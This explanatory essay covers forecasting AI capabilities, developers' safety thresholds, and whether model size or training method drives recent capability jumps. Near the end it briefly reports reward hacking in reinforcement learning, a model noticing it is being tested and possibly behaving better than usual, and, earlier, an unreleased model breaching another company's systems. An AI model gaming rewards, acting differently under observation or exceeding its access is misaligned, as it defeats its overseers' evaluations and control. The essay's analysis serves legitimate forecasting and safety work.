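If a forecast predicts a dangerous ability too early, a developer spends money on safeguards before it needs them and may refuse some harmless requests. If the forecast predicts it too late, people may get the ability before any safeguards exist. Suppose the second mistake is 20 times as bad as the first. Preparing is then worthwhile once the chance of the ability arriving exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, which is long before the ability is more likely than not.

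Forecasters can build this imbalance into how they fit a curve. To estimate the best attainable scores, Zhang and colleagues fitted curves with a rule that penalises each point of underestimate about 49 times as heavily as each point of overestimate. A safety team could use the same rule to set a cautious upper estimate.

Whether an estimate is too high or too low also matters when the model stays the same and the number of users grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to estimate how likely the worst of many thousands of requests would be to produce a harmful answer. Their method underestimated this probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They treat underestimates as the more dangerous error because these give developers a false sense of security.

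A warning also has to come early enough to act on. If training runs grew as fast as the largest data centres, whose capacity has doubled every seven months, the leads that Snell and colleagues achieved would give 6 to 15 months of warning. Better algorithms would shorten that time.

### The margin in developers' safety policies

Developers try to write policies that leave a gap between when they act and when a model becomes dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic, in its original policy, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

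Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, still lists thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. It publishes Risk Reports that assess the danger from its models, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold.

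The thresholds are still worded with some caution. The one for sabotage by AI systems applies once sabotage is plausible, even if no test has demonstrated it. For AI that automates research, Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible. This flexibility is reasonable when tests are poor, but it leaves the company to judge how large the margin should be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The company has sometimes acted before a model reached a threshold. In June 2025, for example, as its models approached the High level for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing.

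The margin was much narrower in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

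OpenAI made its judgement about Astra before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It was already training and testing the model by then, and had to halt many of those jobs until they met stricter security rules. The company then began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

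## Abilities that no existing benchmark measures

Repeated sampling, hints and the other detection methods work only after someone has named the ability to test for. Some researchers expect much larger systems to have important abilities that nobody has named yet. If they are right, a forecaster could correctly predict the score on every existing benchmark and still miss much of what a new system can do.

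### The argument

The idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but argued that we can't simply extrapolate from a few particles to a large collection of them, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. In one of his examples, ammonia, a pyramid of four atoms, turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does so a tenth as often, and nobody had observed a still heavier one doing it. A sugar molecule from a living thing, with about 40 atoms, stays left- or right-handed permanently. Someone who knew only ammonia would have had little reason to expect a molecule to keep one form.

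Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to AI in the 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. Steinhardt likes to forecast by extending trends, but found that new kinds of behaviour kept interrupting them. Erdil reaches a similar conclusion from old forecasts that proved too low, and adds that most of AI's future economic value will probably come from tasks it cannot yet do. Put together, their argument has four premises:

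1. As AI systems grew in the past, they gained new kinds of ability as well as better scores on familiar tasks.
2. Forecasters left most of these abilities out, because they started from what AI could already do.
3. Further growth will keep producing new abilities, perhaps more and more often.
4. Nobody can write a benchmark for an ability that nobody has thought of, so a curve fitted to existing benchmarks leaves these gains out.

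If all four hold, forecasts based on existing benchmarks will understate what much larger systems can do, however well the curves fit.

### What growth has brought so far

Steinhardt gives four main examples. The first is cheap storage, which made it practical for computers to learn from data. Warren Weaver suggested statistical translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 prices. More computing power then made neural networks with many layers practical. These networks do worse than simpler methods when data and compute are scarce, but far better when both are plentiful.

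The other two examples are few-shot learning and grokking. In few-shot learning, a user puts a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as three English sentences with their French translations, and then a fourth sentence without one. The model continues the pattern by translating the fourth sentence, with no change to its weights. Developers previously had to train a translation system on a large collection of translated sentences, but OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text.

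In a chart that Steinhardt reproduces, GPT-3's BLEU score for translation rises from about 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. BLEU can make steady improvement look abrupt, so the curve may exaggerate how suddenly the ability appeared. But the ability isn't an artifact of the metric. A single model that can take on a new task after three examples is a different kind of tool from one that needs retraining for each task.

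Of the four, only few-shot learning clearly supports the argument about larger models. Storage and compute made new methods practical, so researchers built different systems. Grokking occurred when researchers trained a tiny network for longer, and the network learned only the arithmetic they were training it to do.

Steinhardt also lists some less certain cases. In one that is useful to forecasters, training language models to follow instructions made small models worse and large ones better. Anyone who had tried the method only on small models would have dropped it.

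The argument also has a gap, because an ability that nobody has named can still raise scores on existing tests. For example, OpenAI measured few-shot learning with translation and question-answering benchmarks, many of which already existed. A forecaster who followed those scores would have seen GPT-3 improve without knowing why. They would probably have missed the practical consequence, that people could use one model for thousands of tasks its developers had never prepared it for.

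### Whether surprises are becoming more frequent

Steinhardt dates the four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and expects trends to break more and more often. The gaps between those dates are 20, 5 and 1 years. If they had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many breaks would have occurred before the end of 2021, so the list can't establish a rate.

Steinhardt conceded that his list probably reflects selection bias and recency effects. Grokking was a few months old when he included it, and a similarly minor finding from 1993 would have been unlikely to make the list. He still thought that a carefully chosen list would support the same conclusion, and he offered to bet on more sudden changes.

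A different count gives no sign of acceleration. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, finds only two real kinks in AI's main trends: training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons around 2024. But new abilities could have appeared without changing the slope of a measured quantity, which is roughly what happened with few-shot learning.

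The physical examples don't show how often growth changes what a system does, either. It sometimes does, but ten litres of water behave much like one. Physicists could calculate how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction because they had a theory of the process, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Even with a good theory, the calculation can take a long time. Anderson noted that physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the fundamental laws they needed. He also doubted that the simplest cases in physics offer a useful parallel for complex biological and cultural systems.

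Growth can also make a system worse. In one of Steinhardt's examples, 10,000 cars travel down a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 take over an hour because they jam. Some of the surprises he expects from AI are new ways of failing. Benchmarks would not measure these failures either, but the failures would not make a system more capable than its scores suggest.

Steinhardt still defends extrapolation, arguing that experiments on current systems reveal a surprising amount about future ones. An *Appendix* to the series proposes testing this by whether researchers find, within five years, regularities that survive repeated sudden changes. That period ends in early 2027. Scaling laws for loss seem to pass the test, since they have mostly held while models gained abilities that nobody had listed in 2022.

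### What earlier forecasters left out

Erdil's main evidence is the 2016 table of what AI could do, which omitted question answering, programming and mathematics. The table comes from *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), an article for business executives by Andrew Ng, who was leading AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. Ng wrote that almost all recent progress came from systems that turn an input into a simple response, such as a photo into a label. His rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, either then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

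GPT-5's 50% time horizon is more than two hours, about 8,000 times as long. The comparison is a little unfair to Ng, who was describing the AI that companies had already deployed. He also wrote that researchers were exploring other approaches and might well achieve a breakthrough. So the table is good evidence that a list of current uses is a poor forecast, but weaker evidence that experts failed to imagine what came next.

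Two of Erdil's other examples were closer to forecasts. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers might take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Neural networks soon did many tasks that nobody could write rules for. The book *Prediction Machines* later described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, which Erdil considers another case of mistaking the AI of the day for the AI of the future. The description has held up better than he allows, since language models learn by predicting text, but the book's readers would not have guessed how much a system can do by predicting text well.

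All these forecasts were too low, but it is easy to find others that weren't. In 2016, the year of Ng's table, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them. A fair test would include all the forecasts from a given year, which Erdil doesn't attempt.

Reading comprehension is missing from the table, but it already had a benchmark that a forecaster could have followed. Programming is a better example of an unmeasured ability. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs even though it had not been trained specifically to do so. In 2021, OpenAI then released HumanEval, which was long a standard test of writing short programs from a description. Neither Steinhardt nor Erdil systematically checks how many of today's abilities had no benchmark when forecasters overlooked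 them.

A fixed list of tasks has its largest effect in economics. Erdil reconstructs Daron Acemoglu's estimate in four steps:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It would save 30% of labour costs, which make up about half of total costs, so these tasks would become 15% cheaper.
4. A task that costs 15% less gives 17.6% more output for the same money, and 4.6% × 17.6% is about 0.8%.

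The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This estimate depends heavily on which tasks are counted as affected by AI. If new abilities raised the affected share of tasks to 60% and cheaper models made half of those tasks worth automating, the same formula would give a gain of 5.3%.

Erdil calls the original figure reasonable for AI that amounts to better language models, but objects to using it for whatever AI becomes in ten years. The paper considers future tasks, but argues that they will be harder to learn and so yield smaller savings. Even if each task does yield smaller savings, the estimated total could still be far too low, because AI may learn to do many more tasks.

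### Whether new abilities have to keep coming

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disputed this in 2024. They pointed out that scaling laws predict only how well a model predicts text. New abilities had so far come with greater scale, but no known regularity guaranteed that more would follow.

They also described how the supply could run out. If a model can do only the kinds of task that appear in its training data, extra data stops helping once it contains no new kinds of task. They leaned towards this view because language models did poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. Developers were also running short of good text and were under pressure to make models smaller and cheaper. A trend can also end without any sign in the earlier curve, as happened when chip makers stopped raising processor speeds in the 2000s and aircraft makers stopped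 building faster airliners in the 1970s.

Their logical point still stands, but their suggestion that scaling might already be finished now looks wrong. Since 2024, models have learned to reason at length before answering, to complete hours of software work as agents, and to settle long-open problems in mathematics. The best models now do well on tests of unfamiliar puzzles, such as ARC-AGI.

Their claim that scaling alone would almost certainly not lead to human-level AI is harder to judge, because developers have changed much more than scale. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. The new abilities since 2024 are therefore good evidence that AI progress still brings surprises, but only weak evidence about what a model a hundred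 times larger would do.

### Thought experiments as a guide

Even if new abilities are certain to come, a forecaster needs to know which ones to expect and when. *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, another essay in Steinhardt's series, recommends using other guides besides the behaviour of current models. A forecaster can list what people do well and current models do badly, or imagine AI as a perfect optimiser and ask what it would do. The best-known example of the second method is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the planet into paperclip factories.

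In a thought experiment based on few-shot learning, Steinhardt imagines an AI assistant that works for months and learns mostly from what it reads during that time. Its behaviour might depend less on what its developers rewarded in training and more on whatever tendencies it happens to have, such as gathering information. The change could come quickly, since a model learns much faster from its prompt than from further training.

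A thought experiment like this identifies an ability or failure that testers can then measure. For example, they could give an assistant a very long job and check whether its behaviour drifts. Suggesting such tests is probably the most useful thing thought experiments can do for a forecaster.

Thought experiments are much less reliable as predictions. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current models a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and humans 0.3. He also guesses that if an hour's thought can't firmly rule out an idea from one of the three main guides, there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it. He doesn't support either judgement with a record of past predictions. Experiments revealed the sudden changes on his list, and he doesn't claim that a thought experiment predicted any of them.

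A method for predicting dangerous abilities can be worth using even if it is right 30% of the time, because preparing too late is so much worse than preparing too early. But Steinhardt warns that thought experiments tend to get the details wrong. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. Safeguards designed for a single dominant AI might not suit the systems that are actually built.

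### Estimates based on the brain

Steinhardt gives humans a low weight because they are a single example. Erdil uses the brain to answer a different question, for which one example is enough. If a brain can do a mental task, then a neural network with similar resources should be able to do it too. He lists resources that should be sufficient:

- about 10^15 operations a second while running
- about 10^24 operations of training, since a person lives for roughly 10^9 seconds by the age of 30
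- as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the human genome could not hold a larger one

Developers already have the first three for most tasks. They still lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does. Evolution found one, and Erdil argues from physical limits that it must have used much less than 10^45 operations. Since nobody knows how much computation people will need to find such an algorithm, he treats every order of magnitude between what they have spent so far and 10^45 as equally likely. The chance of success is then

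P = log₁₀(growth in total compute) / (45 − log₁₀(compute spent so far))

Erdil expects the total to grow 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. If people have already performed 10^30 operations, 15 orders of magnitude remain, so the growth would cover 3/15, or 20%, of them. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

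His range for the starting point runs from 10^26 to 10^30. The table shows the result before halving for different starting points, along with two lower ceilings for comparison:

| Compute spent so far | Ceiling 10^45 | Ceiling 10^40 | Ceiling 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 16% | 21% | 33% |
| 10^28 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 10^30 | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The starting point makes little difference if we use Erdil's ceiling, but the choice of ceiling matters a great deal. He argues only that the true requirement is well below 10^45, which is a reason to prefer the columns further right. However, developers use much of their compute to train and run products, and only some to look for better algorithms. Counting only the compute used for that search would lower the starting point.

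The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. This ignores how capable current systems are, so the estimate would stay the same even if an AI could do almost everything a person can. The formula also gives a higher chance of success after every failure. If total compute reached 10^33 without success, the next thousandfold increase would have a 25% chance. The estimate is useful mainly as a check on forecasts that put human-level AI decades away simply because current systems score near zero on some tasks.

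The method offers some guidance on which abilities will come first. Erdil expects AI to match people earliest where it has more data than they do and where the brain's own methods are least efficient. He therefore expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than a 2023 study had assumed, and physical skills to be harder. AI's progress in mathematics since then fits this well. But the method can't help with abilities that no person or animal has ever had, because the brain is evidence only for abilities that already exist.

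Brain-based forecasts have a mixed record. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer hardware and predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and estimated that human-level AI was a century or more away. Kurzweil's date now looks much closer to correct than Hanson's. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the most detailed forecast of this kind, centred on the 2050s, about 20 years too late according to Astral Codex Ten.

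Cotra averaged several guesses at how much computation human-level AI would need. The highest adds up the activity of all animal nervous systems throughout evolution, and tiny worms called nematodes account for more than 90% of that total. Astral Codex Ten argues that this hardly matters, because the highest and lowest guesses cancel out and the most plausible one gives almost the same date for human-level AI as the average does. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the worms are a reason to distrust the other guesses too, since averaging helps only if the method behind the guesses is sound. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* reviews further criticisms of the evolutionary total.

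Erdil uses the same figure of 10^45 but derives it from physical limits. Even if his figure did depend on the worms, leaving them out would hardly change his result, because removing nine tenths of the total would lower the ceiling by one order of magnitude and raise his 20% to 21%.

Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress, not in her comparison with brains. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but according to Epoch AI's figures, they tripled its efficiency each year. Including growth in computing power, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. An increase of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date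 agrees with many current forecasts, but nobody can check the model's brain-based target until such a system exists.

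## Whether size or training method produces the surprise

Better training methods caused most of the error in Cotra's 2020 forecast. A surprisingly capable model is evidence that benchmark trends understate what larger systems can do only if its size produced the surprise. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) were both unusually large for their time. GPT-4.5 soon fell behind a model with weaker pretraining, but Mythos Preview performed above its trend.

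### GPT-4.5 and o3

OpenAI made GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, said at the model's release that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. Earlier increases had brought large gains. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and would not dominate the benchmarks. Reasoning models learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

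The figures for a proper comparison came out in late 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in November, measured on held-out text from its own code. Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's losses and with scores for both companies' models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, gives these figures for OpenAI:

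| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The differences in loss look tiny. A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of 40.5%. GPT-4.5 raised that to 41.6%, and Astra to 46.7%.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models, so the 10 points between them are a rough guide to what OpenAI gained from larger pretraining, though nine months of other improvements may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so nearly all of the 22 points between them must have come from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. On a test with a difficulty of 137 and a slope of 0.1, the index formula gives expected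 scores of 27% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4.5 and 77% for o3.

GPT-4.5 is therefore evidence that size still helped, but not that it brought a leap. The comparison is incomplete because OpenAI never released a model with both GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning. If the two gains simply added up, such a model would score about 159. A higher score would mean that a larger base model benefits more from the same later training.

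### When loss fell and scores kept their pace

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, and concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Loss then began to fall quickly. If lower loss brought bursts of new ability, the capability index should have started rising faster.

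OpenAI's AECI score did not rise faster when its models' loss fell faster. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points in 11 months, or 24 points a year, while loss barely changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, while loss fell 70 times as much. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configurations and a point may be harder to gain at the top of the scale. But METR found the same mismatch in two other indexes, its own and Epoch AI's, neither of which changes slope when OpenAI's loss starts to fall faster.

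Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note in which METR researchers suggest a possible reason for the gap between loss and capability measures. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but most capability tests let it write thousands of tokens before it answers, and models differ in how well they use those tokens. Suppose two models both initially get 90% of steps right in a 20-step problem. One never checks its work and solves 12% of such problems. The other has learned to catch and fix half of its mistakes, which raises its accuracy per step to 95% and its success rate to 36%. The two models could still have the same loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note went through less review than its full reports.

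The fall in loss doesn't show what size can do either, because OpenAI hasn't said how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would still like to see the same chart with training compute along the bottom, which is the chart needed to answer this question. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the timing to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity within a few months.

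The measurements may be slightly misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift loss per token, and it says its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

### Mythos Preview's place on the trend

Mythos Preview was the first in a family of Claude models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of earlier models. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which put the model roughly five months ahead of the trend.

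Anthropic also fitted separate slopes to older and newer models. The slope for newer models was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope for older ones, or 25 to 58 points a year, depending on the details of the fit. A range that wide means the result depends on a few models, and Mythos, the last point on the line, has more influence than most. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to research advances its staff made without much help from AI.

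Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released shortly after Mythos, scored close to the trend line. If new methods alone had raised Mythos above the line, and Anthropic had also used them in Opus 4.7, the smaller model should have scored above it too. This is some evidence that size explains the surprise, but it is not decisive, because Opus 4.7 may have been built on an older base model that lacked some of the advances.

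Size could explain the jump even if scale has no sudden effect. Anthropic's line plots scores against dates, so a model that is bigger than usual for its date will score above it. By the figures in the previous section, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, so five months of progress corresponds to about 2.7 times as much effective compute. A run with 2.7 times the compute that the trend implied would produce the whole jump with only the usual gains from scale.

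Anthropic has not published the figure for Mythos, but outside guesses are in that region. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used under 10^26 FLOP each. He considers a case where Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview with the same loss, used 3 × 10^26, which would be at least a threefold increase. If these guesses are about right, someone who knew how much compute went into Mythos would not have been surprised by it, unlike people who based their expectations on the passage of time.

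### The steeper slope

A single jump at Mythos can't account for all the progress since. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit quite well. METR had also concluded, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that progress at Anthropic was speeding up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

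Kaplan's figures allow a check on how much of that slope needs a bigger model:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
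| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(Anthropic's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. 凤凰网 mentions a September release for Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, dates it to 9 November.)

Fable 5.2 scored 9.5 points higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier, in June. That is about 23 points a year, or 1.7 times the slope of the line before Mythos. Nesov guesses that the two models share a base, which Anthropic trained for longer to make Fable 5.2. If so, Anthropic got most of the steeper slope without building a larger model. Opus 5.5 is a clearer case because it belongs to the smaller family but had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.1, released only a month earlier.

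Kaplan's case rests partly on the Sonnet models, which gained about 10 points in eight months with no change in loss. That gain is as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

The bend also seems to have started before Mythos. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, separates the scores in Epoch AI's public index by company. The acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate that year, but their growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning gave both companies the same boost, but gave it to Anthropic later. The data are sparse, and another possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Under either explanation, the steeper slope comes from how Anthropic trains its models rather than from their size.

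### The cybersecurity scores

Mythos Preview attracted the most attention for its skill in computer security. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill resulted from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the skill resembles GPT-3's ability to program, which its developers had not aimed for either.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

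Many people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the tests were nearly saturated. The difference became clear once researchers ran harder tests on the finished model. The existing benchmarks did understate a large model in this case, but the cause was saturation, and new tests of the same kind corrected the understatement within weeks.

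Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance at this. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and no unsaturated public benchmark measures it, so Epoch AI looked at records from 21 organisations. They reported 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

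Those numbers may depend heavily on how much was spent. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The security company AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This weakens Anthropic's case somewhat, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

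The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, ran the closest thing to a controlled test. After they had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. This was only one program, and earlier scans had left little to find, but the result suggests that the model's advantage in finding flaws was modest. Epoch AI thinks the advantage lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

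The seven-month lead in security is also hard to distinguish from the five-month lead in general ability, because its interval starts at three months. The two figures come from different trend lines, so they don't match exactly, but they fit Anthropic's account of security skill rising along with everything else. A forecaster who knew Mythos's general ability could have made a fair guess at its security scores.

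GPT-5.5 makes it harder to attribute the security gains to size. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining loss is close to that of GPT-4.5, a chat model from early 2025. OpenAI therefore produced a model ahead of the security trend in 2026 with hardly any improvement in loss.

### How much belongs to size

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN says that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has confirmed that this figure includes post-training. As Nesov points out, "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely ones.

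Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with less than 10^26 used less than five times as much compute. If better algorithms also tripled efficiency every year for three years, a 27-fold gain, then effective compute grew by up to 135-fold. On a logarithmic scale, size contributed at most a third of that growth and method at least two thirds.

Dividing the credit between size and method assumes that a method helps equally at every size, and many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by 4 at 10^25. A forecaster who measured the benefit only in the small run would expect the large run to have 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, less than a third of the actual 4 × 10^25. The surprise requires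 both the method and the larger size. This interaction is one of the better reasons to think that forecasts from small experiments might be too low.

Scale dependence may be why small experiments find such modest gains from better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public recipe and text collection from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year, well short of the tripling above. The study covered only public methods and left out post-training, which could also explain the shortfall. Its results also show that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better text.

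On this evidence, size explains little of the surprise in AI progress since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025, and improved training accounts for much of Anthropic's gains during 2026. The jump at Mythos is the best candidate for an effect of size, but ordinary returns on about three times the compute would be enough to explain it.

That doesn't refute the claim about much larger systems, because nobody has tested it on these models. If Karpathy's rule holds, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and Nesov's figure for Fable 5 would be 15 times as much. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will use about 1.5 × 10^27, or 75 times as much as GPT-4. Anthropic has postponed the start of that run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so it can work on security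 and alignment.

### What this means for limits based on loss

Loss has advantages as a basis for the common limits that Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Measuring it also doesn't require anyone to name an ability in advance, so it could give some warning of abilities that no benchmark measures.

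The warning would be vague, however. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. "Transformative" is too loose a word to tell a safety team what to test for. Pachocki drew the first link in hindsight, but the second is a forecast that people may be able to check soon. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain found for 2026, the company would enter the forecast range in two and a half months and leave it in four. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, it would take about a year and a half to enter the range.

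Kaplan's main objection follows from the scores. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed o3, which scored 149. Similarly, in 2026, a limit of 0.240 on Anthropic's scale would have blocked an unreleased August model that scored 175.8 and allowed Opus 5.5, which scored 177.4.

Companies could also raise their measured loss on purpose. Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or letting the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Neither has to make the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

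His third objection is that such a limit would encourage heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with the average misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Four models is a very small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than in ordinary use. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

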